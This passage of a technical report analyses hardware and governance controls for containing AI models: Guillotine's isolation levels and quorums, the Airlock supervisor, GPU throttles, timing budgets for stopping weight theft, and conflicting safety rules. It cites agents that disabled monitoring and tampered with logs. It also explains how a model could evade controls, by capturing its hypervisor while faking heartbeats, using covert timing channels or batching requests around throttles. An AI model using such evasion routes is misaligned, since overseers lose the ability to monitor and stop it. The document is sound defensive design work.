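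Some overrides don't appear in a system's design diagrams. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of recent incidents in which AI agents disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Nobody had given those agents override authority, but they could interfere with the monitoring because they had access to it.

Ma and Forzani avoid this problem by giving software no interface to their GPU throttles, and they assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits. But they recognise that an attacker may try to block a trigger from outside the chip. A cryptographic check rejects forged triggers but cannot replace a missing one. If a module acts only on command, anyone who can cut the wire can in practice override it. A heartbeat removes this override, because cutting the wire then triggers the restriction.

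### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues specify who may tighten restrictions and who may relax them in Guillotine, their design for containing a trained model that may be trying to escape. Guillotine is a workshop proposal, so the account below describes its intended behaviour.

Guillotine runs the model and its hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. An ordinary hypervisor shares cores with the programs it supervises, and the traces it leaves in caches and similar structures can reveal what it is doing. No wire connects Guillotine's model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The model's cores cannot control the hypervisor's, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect and change its state, wipe its caches or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory map so that the model cannot create new executable code, which is meant to stop it from improving itself.

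To use any device, even a GPU, the model writes a request into shared memory and sends an interrupt. The hypervisor checks the request, operates the device and writes the result back, so it can veto every input and output. A circuit limits the rate of interrupts so that the model can't swamp the hypervisor.

Above these permanent barriers are six isolation levels.

| Level | What changes | How to reverse it |
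|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses devices under the normal checks | Not needed |
| 2. Probation | Tighter limits on inputs or outputs, or extra logging | Vote |
| 3. Severed | No devices; cores stay on so the hypervisor can examine the model | Vote |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power; switches disconnect network and power cables | Vote, then reconnect |
| 5. Decapitation | Switches damage the cables | Vote, then replace the cables |
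| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Impossible |

A *control console*, an administrator's machine with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores, carries out changes of level. The hypervisor software can move the system to a stricter level but never to a looser one. Seven human administrators can move it either way. They need only three votes for a stricter level, but a looser one takes at least five, cast through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards keys.

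The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. If the hypervisor software fails one of its internal checks, it reboots into the offline level too.

Under the tighten-only rule, a model that captures the hypervisor software still cannot lift a restriction. This improves on the throttle with a key, but it protects only restrictions already in force. A model that captures the hypervisor at the Standard level doesn't need to lift any, because devices are already available. The captured software can approve every request and keep sending heartbeats, which show that the hypervisor is running but not whether it has been captured.

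### The quorum

Any three honest administrators can block a relaxation, which needs five of the seven votes, and any three can impose a restriction. An attacker therefore needs to control five administrators either to loosen the isolation or to prevent the others from tightening it.

Suppose an attacker controls each administrator with probability 0.1, independently. There are 21 ways to choose five administrators from seven, seven ways to choose six, and one way to choose all of them. The chance of controlling at least five, enough for a wrongful relaxation, is

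(21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9²) + (7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9) + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018.

This is more than 500 times better than trusting a single administrator. The same calculation for at least three administrators gives a probability of about 0.026, or roughly 1 in 39, for a wrongful restriction. That is a tolerable risk if the restriction is extra logging. But the three-vote rule, as Mickens and colleagues state it, covers every move to a stricter level, including immolation. A 1-in-39 chance that an attacker can burn down the data centre is much harder to accept, so it would be sensible to require more votes for the two destructive levels.

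The independence assumption matters even more. Administrators may read the same screen, work for the same employer and believe the same forged message. Give a single deception a 1 per cent chance of capturing all seven at once, and leave everything else as before. The chance of wrongful relaxation becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00018) ≈ 0.010,

which is nearly sixty times worse. Asking for more votes doesn't repair it.

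| Votes needed to relax | Chance of wrongful relaxation, administrators independent | With a 1% chance of one deception capturing all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.0000064 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.010 |

Requiring more votes makes the system harder to run. If each administrator is unreachable one time in ten, at least five of the seven are available 97 per cent of the time, but all seven are available only 48 per cent of the time.

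The 1 per cent is invented, but deceptions of this kind happen. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the wallet needed three signatures. All the signers used the same web application, which the thieves had altered through a software developer's computer. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they signed over control of the wallet. Three signatures gave little more protection than one because all three people relied on what that application displayed.

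Something similar may have happened at Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, in April 2026. Drift said an attacker had taken over its Security Council's administrative powers and that about $280 million was gone, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean social engineering. We can't tell from these cases how often deception gets past a quorum, because nobody counts the attempts that fail and the sums at stake attract unusually capable thieves, though the weights of a leading AI model might attract them too.

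The remedies proposed after Bybit mostly add a veto that doesn't depend on what the signers see. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends delaying large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies, and signing devices that display the transaction on their own screens. The separate screens would help only if signers could understand what they show, and Rivas and colleagues found that the genuine and altered requests both contained data that humans cannot easily read.

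### The parts that every level shares

Guillotine's six levels are settings of one loop, not six layers. Only one level is in force at a time, and mostly the same parts select each one.

The misbehaviour detector is one of these parts. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and include it in the *trusted computing base*, the set of parts that must work for the protection to hold. If it misses 5 per cent of escape attempts, and nobody else notices them, the system stays at the Standard level in those cases, so the fire and the cable cutters don't help. Administrators can act without an alarm, but they learn about the model largely from logs that the hypervisor collects.

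Several modules also depend on the console, which loads the hypervisor, receives the alarms and operates the kill switches. In Mickens and colleagues' design, the system goes offline if heartbeats stop, but they don't specify what would operate the switches if the console were lost. One option would be a switch that needs a powered signal to stay connected and opens when the signal stops. Every relaxation also relies on the same seven administrators and the same hardware security module.

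The permanent barriers depend on fewer of these parts. The wiring that separates the cores works even if the detector misses everything and no administrator responds, so it is probably Guillotine's best protection against a model that reads or rewrites its own supervisor. The levels above it help mainly when a detector or a person has noticed a problem.

Edera, which sells hypervisors and so is a competitor of a kind, raises other doubts in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*. It warns that passing all device traffic through the hypervisor cores could create a serious bottleneck for work that needs fast access to GPUs, and that detection tailored to each model could require a new monitor for every new design. Edera also points out that a model able to write convincing emails can do harm through permitted channels without escaping, and none of the example loop's modules would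 block that either.

### A smaller set of powers

The Airlock prototype gives fewer parties the power to relax restrictions. Abdollahi and colleagues put an AI agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and the processor isolates the two from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so it has to send requests to the supervisor's machine, which performs only the operations that the user's policy allows. The agent holds only fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests.

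Trusted firmware enforces the separation. Each machine supplies a policy that names the other as its partner, and one machine can signal the other only if both policies allow it, so each side has a veto. These policies cannot change once installed, and neither the agent's machine nor the host can undo the isolation while the agent's machine is running. The user still chooses which sites and files the agent may reach, so anyone who takes over the user's control channel can widen that list.

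Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their whole design depends on the processor's isolation features, the firmware, and the supervisor's machine with all its software. If an attacker captures the supervisor, enforcement and password protection both fail. The one remaining protection is an external ledger that stores the activity log and never deletes entries. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded it, so an attacker can add false entries later but cannot erase the earlier ones.

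The requirement that every path go through the supervisor holds only approximately. The agent's machine still hands control to the host when it reads certain simulated device settings. If the host is also malicious, the agent and the host could pass information through the values or timing of those reads.

The prototype works, but it runs on an emulator and an inexpensive development board because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available. Abdollahi and colleagues measured its speed and found that throughput between the two machines was 51 to 70 per cent lower than in a comparable setup inside a single machine. They expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. They base their case for its security on an analysis of the design, which doesn't show that the barrier has withstood a determined attack.

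### When a veto becomes leverage

A party that can veto new rules can also shut down the whole system if the old rules expire without a replacement. Aarne and Petrie examine this problem for the rules on flexHEG chips. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states must all sign each new set of rules, so that none can impose rules on another. Each set also expires, as flexHEG licences do, and if the states cannot agree on a replacement, every chip locks down.

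Any one state could then demand concessions for its signature. The danger is greatest if that state has found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would then disable only the other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. That fraction is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. If two out of three states must sign, two can make demands of the third.

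They also describe a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Guillotine's software can only make rules stricter. A ratchet protects the chip's owner from the authorities, whereas Guillotine protects everyone else from the model. Before fixing the direction in hardware, a designer has to decide whether abuse by the authorities or by the model would be worse.

### Powers in the example loop

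For the server with 1 TB of weights, the main worries are the model itself and people who might steal it, so the restrictions should be easy to tighten and hard to relax.

| Restriction | Who can tighten it | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 MB/s | Detector, or any one member of staff, by closing the link | Two of three key-holders can reopen the link, but only to 10 MB/s |
| Hold on large transfers | Any one member of staff, by cancelling | One key-holder, after the timer has run out |
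| Length of the timer | Nobody remotely | Nobody remotely |
| List of destinations | Nobody remotely | Nobody remotely |

The most useful entry is the limit on reopening. A thief with a key that only restores the normal cap would need 28 hours to copy the weights, compared with 80 seconds if the key could remove the cap, and the detector or a member of staff could close the link again at any point. The person who releases files should not hold a key to the link, and the key-holders should read requests on a screen that the server cannot write to.

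The last two rows will annoy people, because someone will eventually have a legitimate reason to add a destination quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows updates to depend on conditions as well as signatures. Here the condition could be that two people visit the rack and replace the memory chip that holds the list. This is still an override, but a remote thief cannot use it without help from someone in the building.

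## Set the timing of the loop

The powers in that table help only if somebody uses them before the copying finishes. At 10 MB/s, copying all the weights off the server takes 27.8 hours, so a key-holder who closes the link at hour 30 is too late. The designer therefore has to add up the delays in the loop and compare the total with the time the thief needs to copy the weights.

### The time budget

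The security writer Winn Schwartau put this comparison into a formula, which he called time-based security:

P > D + R.

P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defenders take to detect the attack, and R is how long they then take to stop it. In his example, a jeweller's shop window breaks at once, so P is zero. The alarm takes one second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, which leaves the shop exposed for 121 seconds. The owner can then ask how much a robber could take in that time.

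Schwartau would set P to zero for computer networks as well, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. In Times Higher Education, he called protection "unmeasurable" and advised companies to speed up detection and reaction instead. That is sensible advice for firewalls, but the hardware cap in the example loop fixes P at 27.8 hours regardless of the thief's skill, as long as the link is the only way out.

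Any progress an attacker makes before the alarm leaves the defenders less time to respond. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, warns that a barrier's delay does not help the guards unless somebody detects the intruder at or before the barrier. If the first sensor is behind a fence, the guards gain nothing from the time the intruder spends cutting through it.

The formula is hard to use in practice. A review of Schwartau's book, *book.review time based security*, praised his explanation but found no grounded method for applying it to a working network, and considered the chapters on layered defences much too short. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) looked for real values in a public database of data breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware, only 150 had an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days and the shortest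 was 10 hours. Only five entries gave an exact time for the data leaving, and in the four where the two times could be compared, the data left before anyone discovered the breach.

Farhang and Grossklags consider these data insufficient, and the database probably omits many thefts stopped within minutes. Monitoring one capped link with a counter is also easier than having staff watch a whole company network. Even so, the example loop will assume detection in six hours, faster than in any of the 150 cases, so its operators would need to show by testing that they can detect a theft that quickly.

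### What each part does to the budget

| Part | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Raises P for bulk copying | Raises D if the detector's data also passes through it |
| Delay | Raises P for the transfers it holds | Raises R if it also holds commands to restrict the server |
| Read-only rules | Close some routes completely | Raise R if the response needs a rule that nobody can change remotely |
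| Signed approval | Slows a thief who wants a restriction lifted | Raises R if closing the link needs signatures too |
| Detector | Lowers D | Causes false trips if it is too sensitive |
| Heartbeat | Limits D when a part falls silent | Causes false trips if the interval is too short |

The delay and the signature check each appear on both sides of the inequality, depending on which commands they apply to. A throttle may also need time to settle at a new limit, which adds to R.

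### The example loop's budget

Under the powers chosen earlier, any one staff member can close the link. Suppose a more cautious operator wants a quorum to agree first, and gathering it takes two hours. If detection takes six hours, the loop takes eight, which leaves 19.8 hours to spare.

Now suppose the operator puts a 24-hour hold on every configuration change, so that a thief with a stolen key can't quickly raise the cap. Closing the link is also a configuration change, so the response grows from 2 hours to 26 and the total to 32. The link then closes 4.2 hours after the copy is complete.

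Another mistake is to send the detector's logs through the capped link, where they queue behind everything else. If this makes detection four times slower, the loop takes 26 hours to react.

| Design | Detect | Respond | Margin | Weights lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum closes the link | 6 h | 2 h | 19.8 h | 288 GB |
| Same, with a 24-hour hold on all changes | 6 h | 26 h | −4.2 h | All |
| Same as the first, with the detector slowed fourfold | 24 h | 2 h | 1.8 h | 936 GB |

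The last design passes Schwartau's test, but the thief still gets 94 per cent of the weights. Giving the detector its own connection is an inexpensive fix.

Even the first design's 19.8 hours is optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. The designer should therefore calculate P from the smallest copy worth stealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that compressing a model to about one bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief can retrain it afterwards. If the server stores each parameter in 16 bits, the compressed copy is 62.5 GB and can be sent out in 1.7 hours, so an eight-hour response is far too slow. The second token bucket suggested earlier, with a limit of 50 GB a day, would lengthen that to about 30 hours, provided the bucket's capacity is small.

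A thief can also steal the weights over several attempts. Each eight-hour attempt copies 288 GB, so after three attempts only 136 GB of the original terabyte is left to steal, which takes less than four hours. The fourth attempt succeeds even though the loop responded as planned every time. Before reopening the link, the operators should count the data already stolen and lower the cap to match, or replace the weights with a new model.

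The cap is easier to lower if less data has to cross the boundary of the protected zone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need large volumes of data inside that zone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further by having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text.

Operators can also make theft harder to start. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting a message out only in reply to an incoming request. A model could then not start a transfer by itself. It would need an outside accomplice to send a stream of requests, which a detector could look for.

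### Delay the lifting of restrictions, never their imposition

The trouble with the 24-hour hold is that it treats all changes alike. A hold of length h on *imposing* a restriction changes the condition to

P > D + R + h,

so every hour of it comes out of the margin, and it does nothing against the theft. A hold on *lifting* a restriction doesn't appear in this condition at all. It has a separate one. If a thief uses a stolen key to ask for the link to be reopened or the cap raised, the staff have until the hold ends to notice and cancel, so

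h > D′ + R′,

where D′ and R′ are the times they need to notice the false request and cancel it. The first condition favours the shortest possible hold on imposing, which is none, and the second favours a long hold on lifting. Mickens and colleagues built a similar asymmetry into Guillotine's votes, and the rule here applies it to time.

A hold on lifting restrictions prolongs every false trip. With one false trip a month, a 24-hour hold adds 288 hours of restriction a year, or 3.3 per cent of the time. An operator who can't accept this should first try to reduce the false trips.

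Some commands tighten some restrictions and loosen others. For example, replacing one approved destination with another removes one route and adds another. The module should carry out the removal immediately and hold the addition. If it can't separate the two, it should hold the whole command and let staff close the link in the meantime.

The rule is hardest to defend when the restriction itself does harm. Suppose the example server also runs a hospital's drug-ordering system. Closing the link at the first alarm might protect the weights but leave a ward without its prescriptions. Guillotine's design could cause similar harm. Mickens and colleagues allow for models that control industrial equipment, yet a single missed heartbeat cuts the power regardless of what that equipment is doing.

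A better answer is to restrict in two steps. Suppose the hospital's essential messages need only 50 kB/s. At the alarm, the throttle drops from 10 MB/s to 50 kB/s at once, without disrupting the ward. A full copy of the weights would now take 231 days, and even the compressed copy would take two weeks. Staff can then take half an hour to move to a standby system or to paper before they close the link completely, and the thief gains at most another 90 MB. The second restriction can wait because the first has already made P very long. The general rule is to impose harmless restrictions immediately and delay the rest only as long as the budget allows.

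This doesn't work if the danger lies in the messages themselves. A wrong dose fits into a few bytes, so P is close to zero at any speed. The loop could block new instructions from the model and keep running the last ones a clinician approved. If that is unsafe too, no timer setting will help, and before it connects the server, the hospital needs a fallback that can take over at once. Somebody also has to choose these responses in advance. Schwartau advises agreeing with management on which reaction follows which alarm, and reports having seen companies come to a virtual halt during attacks because they had no such policy.

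### When the facts change between check and use

A module can check something correctly and then act on it after it has changed. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault.

Suppose the release module hashes a file in the server's memory, finds that the hash matches the approved one, and then reads the file again to send it. The server can swap in the weights between the two reads. The module should instead check and send the copy that the delay already keeps in its own memory.

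The throttle can have the same fault. If its bucket holds 100 MB of credit and two transfers of 100 MB arrive together, it may check the credit for both before deducting it for either, and let out 200 MB. The circuit has to check and deduct the credit in one step that nothing can interrupt.

A long hold makes this kind of fault more likely. Staff may inspect a transfer in its first hour, but the data may not leave until the twenty-fourth. By then the company may have dismissed the person who signed for it, or the approved address may belong to somebody else. The module should repeat the quick checks (hash, destination, validity of the key) at release, and approvals should expire.

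### Heartbeat intervals

Mickens and colleagues don't say how often Guillotine's heartbeats should come. A loop that sends heartbeats over an ordinary network has to allow for lost and late ones. Guillotine sends them over dedicated wiring, which avoids most of this problem.

Suppose the module expects a heartbeat every second and the network loses one in a million. If the module trips on a single miss, it will trip about every 12 days. In Guillotine, recovering from each trip would take five votes and somebody to reconnect the cables.

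The designer should find the longest interruption that occurs in normal operation, including maintenance, and set the timeout somewhat above it. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row does not prevent every false trip, because losses on a network tend to come together. The chance of three independent losses is one in 10¹⁸, but a switch that takes five seconds to restart loses five heartbeats in a row and trips the module.

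The time budget sets the upper limit on the timeout, because a thief who cuts the heartbeat wire can work unobserved until the timeout expires. With a 30-second timeout, the thief could take 300 MB through the 10 MB/s cap, or 375 GB over the 100 Gbit/s link without the cap. A tight cap therefore lets the operators choose a longer timeout and have fewer false trips.

### Licences that outlast the decision to stop

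Licensing is designed to stop a chip after a delay. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without a connection. Each security block on the chip therefore keeps an allowance, which is zero when the power comes on, goes up when a valid licence arrives, and goes down by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

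A short licence would stop all the chips whenever the connection to the licensing authority failed, so the proposed licences last for days, to allow time to restore communication or carry new licences in by hand. But longer licences also delay a shutdown. If the authority decides to stop a chip just after renewing a three-day licence, the chip can run for another three days. In the example loop, adding six hours for detection makes 78 hours, nearly three times as long as the thief needs. To fit the budget, the licence would have to last less than 21.8 hours, and the operators would have to accept that any longer outage stops the server.

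Because the allowance counts operations, it may also last longer than its stated time. Three days of work at full speed is 30 days at a tenth of the speed. The extra time matters little if the concern is a large training run, since the total computation stays the same, but it matters more if the concern is a model that does a small amount of harmful work or a thief who barely needs to use the chip. The authority should also refuse early renewals, or an owner could save up several licences.

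Operators who have the chip in their own building can cut the power, which resets the allowance to zero. For the example loop, a licence is a reasonable backstop in case somebody steals the hardware, but operators shouldn't rely on it to stop a copy in progress.

### Plan for the worst case

All the calculations so far used a single detection time of six hours. If that is an average, it may hide most of the risk. Suppose the detector catches nine thefts in ten after 2 hours and the tenth after 42. The average is still 6 hours, but the loop loses the weights one time in ten. The breach data that Farhang and Grossklags examined are similarly skewed. Defenders discovered about 72 per cent of the attacks in less than the average time, and a few very slow cases pulled the average up.

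Engineers who protect nuclear sites work backward from the end of the timeline. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text, defines the *critical detection point* as the last place on an intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. Only the chances of detection up to that point count. In the example loop, with a two-hour response, the point comes at hour 25.8.

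Suppose the detector examines the link every six hours and has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the theft each time. Four examinations come before hour 25.8, so the chance of catching the theft in time is

1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992.

If the detector is four times slower, only one examination comes in time, and the chance of catching the transfer drops to 70 per cent, even though the table above gave that design a positive margin. With the 24-hour hold, the critical point moves to hour 1.8, before the first examination, so the chance is zero. The 99.2 per cent also depends on the four examinations being independent, and a detector that doesn't recognise this kind of transfer at all will miss it in all four.

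Sandia National Laboratories' course then rates the whole site by its most vulnerable path, since an intruder can choose which path to take. For the loop, the designer would list the routes out of the server and assume for each one the smallest useful copy, the fullest token bucket, the slowest detection and the slowest response. The course stresses using figures measured at the site. Its simplest software treats delays and response times as fixed, and a fuller version lets them vary around an average on a bell curve. A bell curve fits small differences in how fast people walk to a control room, but it doesn't fit the difference in response times between a Tuesday morning and Christmas.

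An intruder can choose when to attack as well as which path to take. The co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 told ground control himself, so detection was immediate. But Farhang and Grossklags recount that he landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not fly before 8:00 on weekdays. Schwartau notes that notifying the right person can take up to 64 hours. That is the time from 5:00 on Friday afternoon to 9:00 on Monday morning. A thief who starts copying at 5:00 on Friday afternoon has all the weights by about 8:45 on Saturday evening.

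An operator with no weekend staff should therefore let the detector close the link without a quorum. If the alarm is false, the link can stay closed until Monday.

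## Check whether the modules weaken or block one another

Leaving the link closed until Monday is harmless only if no other module needs it. Suppose the server's chips renew a 20-hour licence over the same link. If an alarm closes the link on Friday evening, the chips can't renew the licence and it runs out on Saturday. On Monday the staff have two restrictions to lift instead of one. This can happen even when both modules work as designed and each has passed its own tests.

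The earlier argument that an extra veto can't hurt relies on the assumption that no module weakens another. Whoever combines the modules has to check this, both for modules that act on the same hardware and for rules that might contradict each other.

### Throttles on the same chip

Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, tested their GPU throttles singly and in pairs. They configured Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, to resemble an A100 and ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's time.

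A language model responds to a prompt in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt at once, and in *decode* it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic with each piece of data, whereas decode does little and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

The team chose four of ten possible throttles. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores use. The fourth, an idea from Malek's undergraduate thesis, acts on a smaller memory inside each core. The losses below are for cutting a resource to one eighth of normal or, for the slower cache, an eightfold delay.

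| Throttle | What it does | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 80,000 |
| Slower L2 cache | Holds each request for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | No figure |
| Fewer L2 replies | Allows one reply every few cycles | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 |
| Fewer ports in core memory | Makes separate memory banks take turns | 63% | 17% | 5,000 |

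The smaller cache slows prefill because the data that prefill keeps reusing no longer fits. Decode needs less cache space, so it barely slows down. The slower cache slows decode but barely affects prefill, because the GPU can do other work while it waits for data during prefill and has little other work to do during decode.

The headline loss of 80 per cent therefore applies to one phase at a time. Suppose an AI agent that reads long documents spends 80 per cent of its time on prefill. With the slower cache alone, its work takes

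(0.8 × 1.03) + (0.2 × 5) ≈ 1.8

times as long. Adding the smaller cache raises that to about five times, if the two don't interfere. In the terms used for the harm table, the second throttle adds coverage, because it restricts a phase that the first barely affects.

The pair also makes it harder for an agent to get around the slower cache by batching its requests. When a GPU processes many tokens together, the work starts to resemble prefill. In Ma and Forzani's figures, the slower cache becomes less effective than the other three throttles somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, so an agent that can group its requests into large batches may avoid much of a slower cache's effect if that is the only throttle. A model could also rewrite its code to suit the reduced hardware, but Ma and Forzani expect little gain from this because the routines they tested already adapt.

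The throttles are meant to be selective. Six ordinary GPU programs lost far less speed than the language models did, except for one that also depends on core memory. But this selectivity can interfere with detection. Ma and Forzani mention classifying the model's behaviour on the chip itself as one detection method. If that classifier is also a neural network, a throttle on the L2 cache could slow it along with the model it monitors. The throttle on core memory would probably be a better choice in that case, because it can be applied to only some cores.

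Anyone who copies the settling times into a specification should check one of them. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz into about 50 milliseconds, but

80,000 ÷ (1.41 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 57 microseconds.

The mistake makes the throttle look almost 900 times slower than it is, but either time is negligible next to a detector that takes six hours.

All these results come from simulations that leave out detection and assume the chip's circuits are intact. They show how much a working throttle slows a model once something triggers it, but not how often it would be triggered.

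### Masking and amplification

For the pairwise test, Ma and Forzani set each throttle to the depth that brought performance closest to half when it acted alone. Two independent throttles would then leave a quarter:

½ × ½ = ¼.

Most pairs left more than a quarter, so the second throttle achieved less than it would have on its own. A few pairs left less than a quarter.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how both results can arise. Suppose a GPU needs 100 microseconds for the arithmetic in a task, 40 for traffic through the cache, and 40 for traffic to DRAM, the larger memory outside the processor. These run at the same time, so the slowest one determines the total time. Slowing the cache fivefold makes its traffic take 200 microseconds, which halves performance, and slowing DRAM fivefold has the same effect. Applying both still gives 200 microseconds, because the two delays overlap.

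If the cache is shrunk instead of slowed, so that the GPU has to fetch five times as much data from DRAM, the traffic also takes 200 microseconds. But if DRAM is five times slower as well, it takes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 microseconds.

| Throttles | Total time | Performance left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 µs | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 200 µs | 50% |
| Slower cache and slower DRAM | 200 µs | 50% |
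| Smaller cache and slower DRAM | 1,000 µs | 10% |

The pairs that Ma and Forzani describe roughly fit this pattern. During decode, a longer DRAM delay masked part of the effect of a narrower connection to DRAM. Ma and Forzani suggest that the delay spreads requests out, so fewer of them use the narrow connection at once. During prefill, a smaller L2 cache and slower DRAM amplified each other's effects, because the smaller cache sent more traffic to the slower DRAM.

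However, every amplifying pair they name includes a throttle on DRAM, and none of their four recommended throttles acts on DRAM. A designer who installs only those four shouldn't expect them to amplify one another.

The formula for scoring the pairs also needs checking. Ma and Forzani define the score as

log[(P_ab × P_base) ÷ (P_a × P_b)],

where P is performance and the subscripts stand for both throttles, none, and each one alone. They describe a positive score as amplification. But if an amplifying pair leaves 10 per cent, the score is log(0.10 ÷ 0.25), which is negative. The signs come out as described if P stands for running time, so the slip is probably in the formula and not in the results. Someone who reuses the formula with performance figures would pick out exactly the wrong pairs.

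Masking isn't always a disadvantage. If one throttle fails in a fully masking pair, performance stays at 50 per cent, whereas in the amplifying pair it jumps from 10 to 50 per cent, and a restriction that depended on the deeper cut no longer works. Planning for what each throttle achieves alone is safer than relying on amplification.

### Rules that leave no permitted action

Two rules can each be easy to obey and still leave nothing permitted when they apply together. Engineers who design robots and drones have studied this problem using *control barrier functions*. A barrier function h gives every state of a machine a number, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The rule limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens near zero:

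dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. If the machine starts safe and the controller always obeys the rule, h never becomes negative.

Suppose the example server has to send its audit logs out over the capped link. On a busy day it writes 12 MB/s of logs into a 100 GB buffer. Let h be the free space in gigabytes, and let the rule allow the buffer to fill by at most 0.1 MB/s for each free gigabyte. If u is the sending rate in MB/s, the logging rule requires

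u ≥ 12 − 0.1h,

while the throttle requires u ≤ 10. Both are possible only while at least 20 GB is free. An empty buffer that fills at 2 MB/s reaches that point after about 11 hours, so a test that lasts an afternoon would find no conflict.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, describe a way to find such conflicts before anyone switches the machine on. They define a set of barrier functions as compatible if, at every state, a single permitted input satisfies all the rules. Their printed definition puts "for every rule" before "there is an input", which would allow a different input for each rule, but they then correctly work with the set of inputs that satisfy all the rules at once.

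For each state, their method calculates the largest margin by which a single input can satisfy every rule. For the server, sending at the full 10 MB/s gives

margin = 0.1h − 2.

With 100 GB free, the margin is 8 MB/s. Since it shrinks by 0.1 MB/s per gigabyte, this calculation also clears every state down to 20 GB. A second calculation at 10 GB gives a margin of −1 MB/s, so the method stops and reports a conflict. In general, the method divides the safe states into cells, clears as much as it can around the centre of each one, and divides the remainder more finely. If it finishes, its answer is exact, and it always finishes if the rules are compatible with some margin to spare. The work grows quickly with the number of quantities, and dividing each of six quantities into ten parts makes a million cells.

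Testing the rules one at a time can't replace this check. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) makes that point for a machine with limits on both its state and its inputs, like the server. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for a single rule of a certain type, but warns that rules that each pass it may still be impossible to satisfy together.

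Even testing every pair of modules may not be enough. Suppose one rule keeps at least one of two links open so that alarms can get out, another closes link 1 when detector 1 trips, and a third closes link 2 when detector 2 trips. Any two of these rules can hold at once, but all three can't if both detectors trip. If each rule confines continuous settings to a convex range (one without gaps or dents), Helly's theorem shows that the designer only has to check every pair of rules when there is one setting, such as a sending rate, and every group of three when there are two.

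A controller can also watch for conflicts while it runs. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, worked with drones that have limited acceleration. In one of their test cases, the ordinary controller chose a permitted command that led to a state where it could obey either of two rules but not both. Their controller predicts the margin for obeying both rules one step ahead for nine candidate commands, and steers towards one that keeps it positive. Looking one step ahead would give too little warning for the log buffer, but the operators could slow the server down once the free space falls below, say, 40 GB.

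There are several ways to remove the conflict in advance:

- Design each rule as if it had less room than it really has. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which rules designed separately in this way are sure to fit together. Here, the logging rule might assume that only 8 MB/s of the link is available, so the server would have to write fewer logs.
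- Give each rule its own control. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that rules never conflict if they act on the controls in independent directions and the controls have no limits. A separate line for logs would come close to this, but it would also be a second way out of the server, so it should end at a storage device with no outside connection.
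- Merge the rules. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, combine safety rules and physical limits into one smooth function that a controller can always obey. In a governance loop, this would put several modules' rules into one device, and a fault in that device could defeat them all.

### Safe because nothing happens

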